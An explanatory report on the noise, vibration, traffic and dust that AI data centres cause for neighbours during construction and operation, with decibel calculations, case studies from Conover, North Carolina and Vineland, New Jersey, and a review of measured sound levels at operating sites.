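# Local noise and environmental costs of AI data centres during construction and operation

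## The build and run phases of a data centre, and how noise is measured

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, filled with specialised computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Its neighbours live beside a construction site first and an industrial plant afterwards. Either can cause noise, air pollution and pressure on local water, and either might lower nearby house prices. How large are these effects, and does construction or operation contribute more to them?

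The build and run phases of a data centre are hard to compare because they differ so much. The build phase runs from site clearance to the final tests before opening. It is temporary, loud and dirty, and happens mostly by day. The run phase begins when the computers go on. It is quieter but continues day and night for decades. Companies choosing a site typically calculate the cost of owning a data centre over 15 to 20 years, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the Virginia legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). The study covers Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the world.

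### How a site gets built

Crews first clear the trees and grade the land, then lay foundations, put up the structure and install the equipment. Large warehouses are built in much the same way, and data centres differ mainly in the amount of work. Industry representatives told JLARC that about 1,500 workers are on site at the peak of construction of one building. A typical 250,000-square-foot data centre has around 50 full-time staff when it opens.

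According to JLARC, one building takes 12 to 18 months to construct. The largest new ones can take longer. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists a single-storey building of 761,000 square feet in Gray County, Texas, scheduled to take about 25 months, from March 2026 to April 2028. The department's 2025 *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* lists a 14-month schedule for a 126,425-square-foot building in Abilene.

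After a data centre's shell is finished, electricians and technicians still have to fit out the interior, install the racks (the tall cabinets that hold the computers) and connect the network. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, dates construction at the largest AI sites from satellite images and permits. It assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed, or later if the images show no cooling or power equipment by then.

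In the last stage, commissioning, engineers test the cooling, the power supply and the backup generators, which are diesel or gas engines that power the site during an outage. They often run the generators against load banks, machines that turn electricity into heat and so stand in for the computers. Neighbours therefore first hear run-phase equipment before the building opens. Commissioning overlaps with fitting out, and its length is hard to isolate. For one pair of buildings in Indiana, Epoch AI added four months to its usual allowance to cover commissioning and unfinished cooling units. For a Texas campus by the developer Vantage, Epoch adds six months to each building's official completion date for commissioning, installation and similar work.

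Some construction also continues at night. At Abilene, where the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI's Stargate programme, work went on 24 hours a day with thousands of workers, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The first two buildings were running 12 months after their structures began to rise, faster than any other project that Cleanview had measured.

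### Building and running at once

These durations apply to single buildings, but the industry now prefers campuses, which are sites with several data-centre buildings. Work on the next building often starts as soon as the last one is complete, and JLARC estimates that a large site could take as long as seven years to finish. For gigawatt-scale sites, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. For much of the construction period, a campus can have some buildings running while others are still being built.

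The best-dated example is a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs its own chips for the AI company Anthropic. Land clearing began in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were running by June 2025, 16 months later. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* traces what happened next:

| Date | Buildings running | Buildings under way | Power for the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
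| September 2025 | 1–7 | 8–18 | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 12–18 | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 17–18, and ground preparation for 19–32 | 910 MW |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 19–32 | 1,037 MW |
| March 2028 (projected) | 1–32 | none | 1,925 MW |

Epoch inferred several of these dates from roofs and generators visible from above, so they could be months off. If the projection holds, people in New Carlisle will have lived with construction and operation at the same time for about 33 months, and with construction alone for only 16.

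Other campuses show the same pattern. At one, Epoch saw clearing start in October 2023 and five buildings running by June 2025. A year later, four more were still going up. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, opened faster because it started with an existing building. Crews began clearing the adjoining land in February 2025, and the first cluster of computers was running by October. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the roof of the third building was half finished in June 2026, when the site was already among the largest in the world.

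Building the power supply can also overlap with operation. Cleanview found from satellite images that construction of Abilene's gas turbines ended in January 2026, four months after the data centre's first 200 megawatts came online.

### What makes it an AI data centre

From the road, an AI data centre looks like any other data centre, much like a distribution warehouse surrounded by machinery. Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, define an AI data centre as one whose main work is training or running machine-learning models on densely packed chips. They put the power in each rack at roughly ten times that of a conventional company's racks. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so the cooling system must also remove roughly ten times as much heat from each rack.

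AI data centres also have a steadier load than ordinary ones, where demand rises and falls with the working day. Bray and Dominici describe AI sites as running near their peak for sustained periods, though Epoch AI puts average consumption at the sites it tracks at 60 to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site can run steadily from noon to midnight and still be well below its rated maximum, and for someone trying to sleep nearby, the steadiness matters most.

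Air alone has difficulty removing enough heat from dense racks, so operators tend to use liquid cooling, in which a fluid carries heat away from the chips. The heat still has to leave the site, usually through outdoor fans, and cooling equipment is the main continuous source of noise at a data centre. Liquid cooling is common at AI sites but not universal. New Carlisle, one of the largest, cools its buildings directly with air.

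Most data centres built in the past draw 1 to 2 megawatts or less, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026). New requests for a grid connection generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach 1,000. By late November 2026 the largest AI site known to Epoch AI was Colossus 2, at 1,246 megawatts. JLARC puts the power use of a Virginia town of 10,000 people at about 10 megawatts, so Colossus 2 at full capacity would use as much as roughly 125 such towns. Epoch's 99 sites had a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

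Those site figures are for "IT power", the electrical capacity for the computers alone. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%. The site figures are estimates, and Epoch expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Few local grids can supply a gigawatt at short notice, so some developers build their own power plants. On-site gas turbines run continuously, alongside the grid or in place of it, whereas backup generators mostly sit idle between tests. Abilene began with 360 megawatts of turbines, and the turbines for Colossus 2 stand just across the state line in Mississippi. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, though many of these projects may never get built. Bray and Dominici recommend studying sites with turbines as a separate category, since their constant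 low-frequency noise is closer to a power plant's.

### Decibels, distance and adding sources

Noise is the most common complaint from neighbours of running data centres, and its units are easy to misread. The decibel (dB) expresses a ratio on a logarithmic scale. Sound pressure level, which a meter reads at a particular spot, compares the pressure fluctuations in the air there with a reference of 20 micropascals, about the faintest sound a healthy young ear can detect. Each 10 dB increase means ten times the sound energy, and most people hear it as roughly twice as loud.

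Manufacturers usually quote the sound power level instead. This is the total sound a machine emits, regardless of distance, in decibels relative to one picowatt. It relates to the sound level at a given spot much as a heater's wattage relates to the warmth you feel across the room. A chiller with a sound power level of 100 dB does not produce 100 dB in a nearby garden, so it is a mistake to compare that figure directly with a limit on the sound level there.

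Geometry links them. Sound from a small source on hard, open ground spreads over a half-sphere with an area of 2πr², where r is the distance in metres. Dividing the sound power by that area and converting to decibels gives

Sound pressure level = sound power level − 20 log₁₀(r) − 8

The 100 dB chiller therefore produces 72 dB at 10 metres, 52 dB at 100 metres and 46 dB at 200 metres. Each doubling of the distance quadruples the area over which the sound spreads, and 10 log₁₀(4) is about 6, so the usual rule is that a point source loses 6 dB per doubling.

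The rule holds for real equipment only from far enough away. Consultants measured an enclosed emergency generator at SYD05, a Microsoft data centre in New South Wales, and Bray and Dominici reproduce the results: 75 to 77 dB(A) at 1 metre, and 52 to 58 dB(A) at distances of 20 to 60 metres. Starting from the reading at 1 metre, the rule predicts lower levels, about 50 dB(A) at 20 metres and about 40 at 60. The likely reason for the difference is that a generator of this kind is as big as a trailer. Close to its side, sound arrives from the whole surface, and the level falls slowly until the listener is far enough away that the machine looks small. Other noise on the site may also have contributed. A reading taken close to a machine is therefore a poor basis for estimating the noise at a house down the road.

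Noise from separate sources adds by energy. Doubling the energy raises the level by 10 log₁₀(2), or about 3 dB, so two machines that each give 50 dB at a window give 53 dB together, and ten give 60 dB. JLARC found a median of 35 generators per data-centre site in Virginia; if all of them ran at once, at the same distance from a listener, they would be about 15 dB louder than one. When one source is much louder than another, the quieter one adds little, so 50 dB and 60 dB combine to 60.4 dB. It is also hard to quieten a plant by switching machines off, because turning off half of a bank of identical fans lowers their combined level by only 3 dB.

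### dB(A) and dB(C)

People hear low frequencies less well, and sound meters adjust for this. A-weighting, written dB(A), subtracts about 19 dB from a sound at 100 hertz, 26 dB from one at 63 hertz, and nothing at 1,000 hertz. C-weighting, written dB(C), subtracts less than 1 dB at any of these frequencies. A steady 60 dB hum at 100 hertz therefore measures about 41 dB(A) and 60 dB(C). Nearly all community noise limits use dB(A), which can mislead where most of the sound is a low hum.

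Low-frequency noise is sound between about 20 and 200 hertz, heard as a hum or rumble. Infrasound is below that range, and most people cannot hear it at ordinary levels. A tone is sound concentrated at one frequency, such as a fan's whine or the 120-hertz hum of an American transformer, and it tends to stand out even when the overall level is modest.

### Averages, nights and the day-night level

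Outdoor sound varies from second to second, so regulators use averages. The most common is the equivalent level, Leq, the constant level that would carry the same energy over the same period. Loud periods count heavily in this average, so half an hour at 70 dB(A) and half an hour at 50 dB(A) give an Leq of 67 dB(A).

Acentech's *Good Noise Neighbor*, a guide by a firm of acoustic consultants, describes the sound during one mid-afternoon hour near a fairly busy country road. The level ranged from 34 to 75 dB(A), and the average, or Leq, was 59. The L90, the level exceeded for 90% of the time and a common measure of background sound, was only 43. If a data centre added a constant 50 dB(A) there, its noise would be 9 dB below the average and 7 dB above the background. Passing cars would drown it out, but it would be plainly audible between them. A developer who described the existing sound by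 its Leq and a neighbour who described it by its L90 would both be correct.

Night matters more than day, and there are two usual ways to allow for it. The night level, Lnight, is an Leq over the night hours alone. The day-night level, Ldn, covers all 24 hours but adds 10 dB to everything between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. before averaging. For a source with a constant level L, the fifteen daytime hours count once each. The nine night hours count ten times each, since 10 dB is a factor of ten in energy. So

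Ldn = L + 10 log₁₀[(15 × 1 + 9 × 10) / 24] = L + 10 log₁₀(4.375) ≈ L + 6.4

A plant that emits a constant 50 dB(A) has a day-night level (Ldn) of 56.4 dB. The European day-evening-night level, Lden, which also adds 5 dB to four evening hours, is likewise 6.4 dB above the level of a constant source. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid report that in 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency identified 55 dB Ldn as the level at which noise causes annoyance and interferes with outdoor activity. A constant source reaches that level at 48.6 dB(A). At Virginia sites that had drawn complaints, JLARC found readings of 40 to 59 dB(A), which included background sound. If those readings held day and night, the day-night levels would be roughly 46 to 65 dB.

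The same formula can be used to compare the two phases. If a construction site produces an average of 60 dB(A) at a house for ten daytime hours and is then silent, its Ldn is 60 + 10 log₁₀(10/24), or 56.2. That is almost the same as the Ldn of the 50 dB(A) hum, although the site would sound twice as loud to a neighbour while it was working. If the crews work around the clock, as they did at Abilene, the site's Ldn rises to 66.4. Ldn also doesn't reflect how many years the noise lasts, so eighteen months at 56 and twenty years at 56 get the same score.

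## Noise, vibration and traffic during construction

Construction noise changes from month to month as crews switch from chainsaws to cranes, and the machines move around a site that can be a mile across. To predict what a neighbour will hear, American consultants usually calculate each machine's noise separately and add up the results. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) traces this method to the Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1970s, and the Federal Transit Administration (FTA) has its own version.

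### Predicting the noise

The calculation starts from a reference level, the highest sound pressure level a machine produces at 50 feet (15 metres). FHWA's *Construction Noise Handbook* gives reference levels for more than fifty machines, mostly from measurements during the building of Boston's Central Artery road tunnels. It also gives each machine a usage factor, the share of the time that it works at full power. Sacramento's electricity utility, SMUD, writes out the FTA formula that combines these with distance:

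Leq = reference level + 10 log₁₀(U) − 20 log₁₀(D/50) − 10 G log₁₀(D/50)

U is the usage factor, D is the distance in feet, and G is a constant that depends on the ground. On hard ground G is zero, so the last term is also zero.

Suppose a dozer, an excavator, a dump truck and a scraper, which strips off soil and carries it away, are grading a site with hard ground. All four have a usage factor of 40%, and 10 log₁₀(0.4) is about −4, so each averages about 4 dB less than its highest level. Distance reduces the noise by another 20 dB at a house 500 feet away, which is ten times the reference distance of 50 feet, and by 29.5 dB at 1,500 feet.

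| Machine | Highest level at 50 feet, dB(A) | Average at 50 feet | Average at 500 feet | Average at 1,500 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraper | 84 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 50.5 |
| Dozer | 82 | 78.0 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Excavator | 81 | 77.0 | 57.0 | 47.5 |
| Dump truck | 76 | 72.0 | 52.0 | 42.5 |
| All four together | | 83.6 | 63.6 | 54.1 |

Ten daytime hours of this work would give a day-night level of about 60 dB at the nearer house and 50 dB at the farther one. Only the level at the nearer house would exceed the Environmental Protection Agency's 1974 annoyance threshold of 55 dB.

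These figures are rough. Soft ground such as grass absorbs some of the sound, and if G were 0.5 the levels would be 5 dB lower at 500 feet and about 7 dB lower at 1,500 feet. Noise varies between machines, even of the same model. In a 1973 survey that FHWA reproduces, contractors measured peaks of 85 to 94 dB(A) at 50 feet from Caterpillar D9 dozers. Noise levels also change as machines move around the site. A dozer would be 26 dB quieter at 2,000 feet from a garden than at 100 feet.

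### From tree clearing to steelwork

Crews clear the trees first, with dozers and chainsaws. A chainsaw reaches 84 dB(A) at 50 feet, about as loud as a scraper. Earthworks follow, and on a campus such as New Carlisle, crews repeat them to prepare the ground for later buildings.

Foundation work can be the loudest stage of construction, though many sites need neither piling nor blasting. Where the soil is weak, contractors may hammer piles into it, and FHWA measured 101 dB(A) at 50 feet from an impact pile driver. At 500 feet, each blow reaches 81 dB(A), and the average is 74 dB(A) with a usage factor of 20%. That average is 10 dB higher than for the four earthmoving machines combined, so running them at the same time would raise it by only 0.4 dB. Where rock lies near the surface, crews break it up with a hydraulic hammer mounted on an excavator (90 dB(A) at 50 feet) or blast it. FHWA's figure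 for blasting, 94 dB(A) at 50 feet, is a contract limit with no field measurements behind it. It would correspond to 74 dB(A) at 500 feet, in a burst lasting a second or less.

A concrete pour is quieter, averaging about 60 dB(A) at 500 feet with one pump and two mixer trucks. Pours are a problem mainly because they are hard to interrupt. Concrete starts to set within hours of mixing, so crews try to finish a large slab without stopping, and in hot weather they often start before dawn.

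During steelwork, tools driven by compressed air are louder than cranes, averaging 62 dB(A) at 500 feet compared with about 53 dB(A) for a crane.

Reversing alarms are easy to hear but barely change average noise levels. The closest match in FHWA's equipment list is a warning horn, which reaches 83 dB(A) at 50 feet and sounds 5% of the time. Adding it to the four earthmovers raises the average at 500 feet from 63.6 to 63.8 dB(A). When it sounds, though, the horn reaches 63 dB(A) at that distance, about as loud as the engines combined, and it stands out because it is a tone. Its effect would hardly show in a sound study that reports only averages.

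### Vibration

Some machines also shake the ground. FTA's *Transit Noise and Vibration Impact Assessment Manual* (2020) covers this with a similar calculation. It uses peak particle velocity (PPV), the highest speed at which the ground moves as a wave passes, and a reference distance of 25 feet:

PPV = PPV at 25 feet × (25/D)^1.5

A typical impact pile driver produces ground vibration of 0.644 inches per second at 25 feet, falling to 0.08 at 100 feet and 0.007 at 500 feet. The US Federal Transit Administration uses 0.2 inches per second as the level at which an ordinary timber-framed house might suffer damage such as cracked plaster, and vibration from piling drops below that at about 55 feet. People can feel vibration from about 0.007 inches per second, so a neighbour 500 feet away might just feel the piling, though it is very unlikely to damage their house. A vibratory roller, used to compact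 soil, produces 0.21 inches per second at 25 feet, and few people would feel it beyond about 240 feet.

The formula does not apply to blasting. Vibration from a blast depends mainly on the weight of explosive that goes off at one instant, so contractors limit the vibration by splitting the charge into many small ones fired milliseconds apart.

### Commissioning

During commissioning, engineers run the backup generators at full load, often using load banks with noisy fans. They also run the cooling plant at full capacity to check that it can cool the building on the hottest days. A fan at full speed is roughly 15 dB louder than the same fan at half speed, so neighbours may hear the cooling at its loudest before the computers are working.

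Readings from Microsoft's SYD05 site in Australia allow a rough estimate of generator noise. If the lowest reading, 52 dB(A), applies to one enclosed generator at 60 metres, that generator would produce about 34 dB(A) at 1,500 feet. Thirty-five running together, the median number for a Virginia site, would produce about 50 dB(A). This is about 4 dB quieter than the four earthmovers at the same distance, but the sound would be steadier and lower in pitch. Generators without enclosures would be far louder.

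Engineers typically test generators one by one before running them together, so their combined noise should last hours or days rather than months. On a campus, though, engineers repeat the tests for each new building.

### Traffic

Construction brings far more vehicles to a data centre than operation does. At the peak of one building's construction, 1,500 workers would make 3,000 car trips a day if each drove alone. The 50 or so staff of the finished building would make about 100.

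Deliveries add truck traffic. A six-inch floor slab for the 761,000-square-foot building in Gray County, Texas, would take about 14,000 cubic yards of concrete. A mixer truck carries around 10 cubic yards, so the slab alone would need about 1,400 loads, or 2,800 truck trips past the neighbours, counting the return journeys.

JLARC concluded that data-centre construction can be especially disruptive to nearby homes because of its scale, with thousands of workers on site and many truck deliveries. In one Virginia neighbourhood, heavy vehicles damaged the main access road and, residents said, sometimes blocked school buses and emergency vehicles. JLARC's evidence on construction consists of residents' accounts like this one, and its sound readings all come from operating data centres.

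In *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center*, from the Philadelphia public radio station WHYY, Charles-Antoine Beyney, head of the developer DataOne, argued that traffic should fall sharply once a site is complete. By contrast, he said, a big Amazon warehouse would have hundreds of trucks coming and going all day.

### Conover, North Carolina

People living next to Microsoft's data centre site in Conover have faced a long build phase. WHQR's *What happens when a data center moves into your backyard?* reports that officials and civic leaders gave a standing ovation when Catawba County announced four Microsoft data centres in 2022. Work on the Conover site began in 2024, and it now borders about two dozen homes on Smithfield Drive on three sides.

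Charcie Chavis, who lives beside the site, told Newsweek for *What It's Really Like to Live Next to a Data Center* that crews started work before dawn and poured concrete late into the night. Chavis expected to hear them at 2:30 a.m. and said it was impossible to get three hours of quiet after work. Red dust from the cleared land covered the house and everything outside it. Another resident, Hannah Mullis, told WHQR the dust built up so quickly that Mullis's mother had to pressure-wash the house several times a month. People in the household have asthma. Hailey Vang, who has lived on the street for 18 years, reported constant noise and dust since 2024.

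Microsoft did not dispute these accounts. A spokesperson told Newsweek that the company knew of the concerns and was working with its contractors to "minimize construction impacts on the local community". Randy Isenhower, chair of the county commission, expressed some sympathy and said the work would eventually end. Isenhower also argued that the investment would hold down property taxes, and said Microsoft had agreed to give up its local tax incentives.

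But construction may continue for years. The county and its cities called the development a 10-year project in a statement quoted in WSOC TV's *Neighbors fed up with dust, noise from Microsoft data center construction* (2026). The project covers four sites, so building next to Smithfield Drive may not last the full ten years. Still, construction there had lasted about two years by the summer of 2026, longer than a single building usually takes.

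Neither Newsweek nor WHQR reported any sound measurements, so the levels at these homes can only be estimated. A pour that averages 60 dB(A) at 500 feet would be 17 dB above the daytime background that Acentech recorded near a fairly busy country road, and the night-time background on a residential street is probably lower. If crews who normally work ten daytime hours also worked from 2:30 to 7 a.m. at the same volume, the day-night level would rise by 7.4 dB. Having work on three sides also makes it less likely that the noisiest machines are far away on any given day, or that the wind is carrying the dust somewhere else.

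### Vineland, New Jersey

In Vineland, residents and the developer disagree about whether the noise comes from construction or operation. DataOne broke ground there in 2025 on a 300-megawatt AI data centre, which Nebius will use to supply Microsoft with computing power. That summer, the son of Scott Montgomery, who lives about half a mile from the site, began to complain of a steady noise like helicopters.

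By spring 2026, neighbours were complaining to WHYY of a whining, metallic noise that kept them awake. In the Philadelphia Inquirer opinion column *The annoying buzz of our AI future is keeping Vineland awake*, Montgomery described a hum that came and went unpredictably and lasted for hours, often in the middle of the night. Another neighbour, the retired highway construction worker Mike Gentile, compared the sound to running generators.

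DataOne's officials said that any noise came from construction and that the finished site would not be a nuisance. They also denied breaking any noise ordinance. Beyney told WHYY that the company was using earth banks, trees and mufflers to contain the sound. However, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that one completed building already had three data rooms running.

Evidence supports Gentile's guess. In August, a thermal drone flown by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight showed 45 of the site's 62 gas generators running. Each was the size of a tractor-trailer, and none had a state permit. DataOne later gave the start dates in a letter to the state regulator, which Simon obtained through a records request (*REVEALED*, 2026). Sixteen generators started up in October 2025, another 16 in early February 2026, and all 62 had run by June. So 32 were already in service when DataOne was blaming construction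 that spring. If the generators are equally loud and run together, going from 16 to 62 raised their combined sound level by nearly 6 dB.

DataOne was probably right that construction caused some of the noise. By its own dates, no generator had started when Montgomery's son first complained in the summer of 2025. The generators are hard to assign to either construction or operation. According to *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal* (Simon, 2026), DataOne describes them as temporary and says that quiet fuel cells will replace them. But some of them ran while the data centre was already serving a customer, so neighbours understandably doubt that the noise will stop when the builders leave. DataOne's plans in the spring also called for the site to generate 85% of its own electricity permanently.

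Cumberland County's health department received more than 100 noise complaints from March onwards, and they continued through the summer. Many named generators as the likely source. Tiffany Leone-Vespa, who lives about a mile from the site, told Simon that the noise sounded like an aeroplane behind the house. In *"You sold us out!" Vineland residents keep fighting anyway* (2026), the radio host Eric Johnson described another family a mile away, whose daughter's windows shook with a constant hum.

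In September New Jersey's environmental regulator fined DataOne $1.07 million and gave it 45 days to apply for permits, while allowing the generators to keep running during that time. The regulator's inspectors had seen no generators on their previous visit, in December 2025, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined $1M for operating natural gas generators without permit* (2026). DataOne says 16 were running by then. In December 2026 local families filed a proposed class action against Microsoft and other companies over noise and vibration, according to EconoTimes' *Families Sue Microsoft Over Alleged Noise at New Jersey Data Center* (2026).

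### Reducing the noise

Contractors can reduce noise most from stationary machines. In compressor tests from the 1970s that FHWA reprints, a standard Ingersoll-Rand model measured 90 dB(A) at 7 metres and the silenced version 75 to 76. Similar enclosures work for pumps and generators. Contractors can also cut piling noise by using an auger rig, which drills a hole for the pile instead of hammering the pile in. It reaches 84 dB(A) at 50 feet, 17 dB less than an impact pile driver, but drilling doesn't suit every soil and can be slower. If the haul roads form a loop, trucks seldom have to reverse, so there are far fewer reversing alarms.

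Dozers and excavators are harder to quieten because they move around in the open. A wall or earth bank that hides them from view can cut the noise in a garden by 5 to 10 dB, but it is much less effective for an upstairs bedroom or against noise from a crane. Vang wanted Microsoft to put up a barrier in Conover but was not confident that it would solve the problem.

Halving the number of machines reduces the noise by only 3 dB, and if the job then takes twice as long, neighbours receive the same total sound energy. Developers in a hurry instead use more machines and work longer hours, as Crusoe did at Abilene.

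Limits on working hours are therefore probably the most effective control, at least for sleep. *Construction Impacts & Our Data Centers*, a fact sheet from the developer DC BLOX, lists approved hours first among its measures, which also include planned delivery routes and, for dust, water trucks and street sweepers. It gives no figures for how well these measures work. Large concrete pours are the hardest to fit into a working day, so they are the most likely to need an exception.

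Advance notice lets people plan around a night-time concrete pour or a generator test, though it does not reduce the noise. Montgomery in Vineland was troubled partly by never knowing when the hum would start again. Neighbours in Conover complained more broadly that they felt excluded from the conversation about the project, four years after the county had announced it (Montes Lara, 2026, *Catawba County data center neighbors say they feel left out*).

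## Noise from a running data centre

Neighbours hear fewer kinds of machine once construction ends, but most of these machines run day and night. They include the cooling equipment, the transformers and, at some sites, gas turbines. The backup generators run only some of the time.

### Fans

A fan makes two kinds of sound. Turbulent air produces a broad rush with no particular pitch. There is also a tone, because each blade sends out a small pulse of pressure as it passes a fixed point such as a strut. Its frequency is

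Tone in hertz = number of blades × revolutions per minute / 60

A six-blade fan turning at 1,180 revolutions per minute (rpm) hums at 118 hertz, roughly a low B flat, because 118 blades pass a given point each second. Bray and Dominici describe how consultants found a strong 118-hertz tone in broadcast audio of Atlas Power's data centre near Williston, North Dakota. Motors on a 60-hertz supply run at a few standard speeds, one of them about 1,180 rpm, so the consultants inferred that the fans had six blades. The recording was uncalibrated, so they could determine the pitch of the noise from it but not its level at anyone's home.

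Loudness depends heavily on speed. When a given fan speeds up or slows down, its sound power changes by about

50 log₁₀(new speed / old speed)

Upsite's *Server Acoustical Noise Versus Inlet Temperature*, a blog post by a company that sells airflow products, checks this rule against an example from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. A server fan is about 4 dB louder when it runs 20% faster and about 15 dB quieter at half speed.

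A fan at half speed moves half as much air, so an operator needs two of them to match one fan at full speed. Together, the two would still be 12 dB quieter and would use about a quarter of the electricity, since a fan's power demand rises with the cube of its speed. Installing extra fans and running them all slowly is therefore one of the best ways to quieten a site, though it takes more money and space.

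The noise also depends on the weather. Fans run faster and louder on hot afternoons, so a survey on a cool day can miss the loudest conditions. Cooler night air reduces the noise somewhat, but less at an AI site, where the computing load may hardly fall.

### Chillers and cooling towers

Many data centres cool their halls with chillers, which work like very large refrigerators. A compressor drives the refrigerant, and in an air-cooled chiller, fans blow the heat away outdoors. The compressor adds a tone, often higher than the hum of the fans. In a cooling tower, fans draw air through falling water and some of the water evaporates, so neighbours may hear the water as well as the fans.

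Bray and Dominici put the sound power level of a chiller or tower at about 95 to 120 dB, with most of the fan noise at low frequencies. For towers with propeller fans, engineers use a rule of thumb:

A-weighted sound power level ≈ 86 + 10 log₁₀(fan horsepower)

Cooling towers with 1,000 horsepower of fans would emit about 116 dB(A) of sound power. Over hard, open ground, the sound level would be 54 dB(A) at 500 metres and 48 dB(A) at one kilometre. A thousand horsepower is about 0.75 megawatts, so a gigawatt campus cooled this way would probably have many times more fan power. Ten times the fan power would add 10 dB.

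Nobody has tested this rule at data centres. It comes from decades-old work on cooling towers, and Bray and Dominici propose checking it against measurements at modern sites. It also works only for fans at their rated power. A fan at half speed draws an eighth of the power, so the formula gives a noise reduction of 9 dB, but the real reduction is about 15 dB.

### Transformers

Transformers, which lower the grid's voltage for the equipment, hum because their iron cores change length very slightly when magnetised. The change is the same whichever way the core is magnetised, so it happens twice in each cycle of the current. This shakes the surrounding tank at twice the mains frequency, or 120 hertz in North America and 100 hertz in Europe and Australia. Weaker tones at multiples of that frequency make the hum buzz.

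The transformer hums whenever it is connected, even if the computers are idle, so the noise can begin before a data centre opens. Vibrationdata's *Data Center Noise & Vibration* notes that people find a pure tone considerably more annoying than noise with the same energy spread across many frequencies. Standard assessment methods therefore add 3 to 6 dB to a tonal sound, so a 45 dB(A) hum would count as 48 to 51 dB(A).

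Large transformers typically measure 60 to 75 dB(A) within two metres, according to Bray and Dominici, so a single transformer is seldom the loudest machine on a site. However, its tone can be very close in pitch to a fan's. If tones of 118 and 120 hertz reached a garden at similar strength, they would drift in and out of step twice a second, which a listener would hear as a throb.

### Backup generators

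Backup generators are much louder than transformers close up. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI), a non-profit in Washington, says that large diesel units can reach 105 dB and that operators test them at least once a month. A site with 35 generators, the median in Virginia, would have about 17 hours of engine noise a month if staff tested each one separately for half an hour a month. Testing several at once is louder but finishes sooner.

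Epsilon Associates' *Reference Sound Level Report* (2026) shows what neighbours might hear during a full-load generator test. In June 2026 the firm, which was working on DC BLOX's planned Indianapolis data centre, left three calibrated meters beside a small DC BLOX site in Conyers, Georgia, roughly 250 to 650 feet from the plant. Staff ran the site's two 3-megawatt diesel generators at full load for about half an hour, and the engines were clearly audible at all three meters.

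Sound in the band around 100 hertz was 14 to 22 dB higher during the test than at 8 p.m. that day. Epsilon's readings for each frequency band add up to about 59 dB(A) and 76 dB(C) at the middle meter, including some noise from a rock crusher on a neighbouring property. Yet Epsilon found no "prominent discrete tone" while the generators ran. Under the American standard it used, a low-frequency band must exceed both neighbouring bands by 15 dB to count as a tone. At the middle meter, the 100-hertz band was only 8 or 9 dB higher than its neighbours. Bray and Dominici recommend analysing the sound at a resolution of 1 hertz, because comparing bands in this way can miss weak but audible tones.

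Backup generators make more noise in an outage than in a test. At SYD05, Microsoft's site in Australia, staff test the 62 generators two at a time. If an outage started all 62, the combined noise level would be about 15 dB higher than in a test, and each engine would also be running at a higher load.

### On-site gas turbines

A gas turbine makes a high-pitched whine from its spinning machinery and a low rumble from its exhaust. Enclosures and silencers can reduce both, but the rumble is harder to stop. Turbines may keep running while the cooling fans slow down on a cold night, so the noise neighbours hear varies less with the time of day.

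### The measured record

For their 2026 review, Bray and Dominici, who are both at Harvard, looked for every large data centre with a published sound level or frequency analysis. They searched scientific databases, local government records, lawsuits and news archives, and graded each figure by its origin:

1. peer-reviewed measurements with calibrated, high-precision meters and published frequency data
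2. government, regulatory or legal records
3. reports by professional consultants with calibrated instruments
4. measurements reported by journalists
5. uncalibrated readings by residents

None of the figures received the top grade. Bray and Dominici found essentially no peer-reviewed study measuring noise from a named large data centre in the United States, and Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid found few systematic studies of data-centre noise.

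The grades are based on where a number came from and are a poor guide to its accuracy. For example, an allegation in a lawsuit gets the second grade, above a consultant's calibrated survey. Readings range from 39 to above 70 dB(A), but this is not the range that neighbours hear, because some were taken in gardens and others beside a machine. The readings also cover different lengths of time. Bray and Dominici therefore do not average them or compare the whole set with night-time limits.

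| Site | Reported level | Origin of the figure | Character of the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Oak, Virginia | 58–65 dB(A) before new fans, 48–55 after | Mostly residents' meters | Tones at 70–140 Hz |
| Chandler, Arizona | 45–50 dB of general background | City official | Tone at 630–1,000 Hz |
| Southaven, Mississippi | 39–70 dB(A) | Mayor's readings | Whine and low rumble |
| Sterling, Virginia | 51–53 dB(A) | County supervisor, at a residential property line | Hum and vibration |
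| SYD05, Australia | 30–32 dB(A) predicted near homes | Consultants, from readings beside the machines | No frequency data published |
| Virginia complaint sites | 40–59 dB(A) | Local staff | Constant drone or hum |

### Great Oak and Chandler

Great Oak is a housing estate in Prince William County, Virginia, next to Amazon data centres on Tanner Way. Residents complained to the county police in May 2022. Bray and Dominici list night-time readings there of up to 65 dB(A) and a 2022 evening reading of 69.4 dB(A). John Lyver identified tones at 140, 730 and 1,200 hertz in *Noise Analysis for PW County Data Centers* (2024), a briefing to the county's advisory group. Neighbours could therefore have been hearing a low hum and a whine together.

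Amazon then replaced fans, which residents said cost about $30 million. Noise readings fell by about 10 dB, from 58–65 to 48–55 dB(A), which most people would hear as roughly half as loud. Slowing the original fans to 63% of their speed would have cut the noise by about as much, but they would have moved 37% less air.

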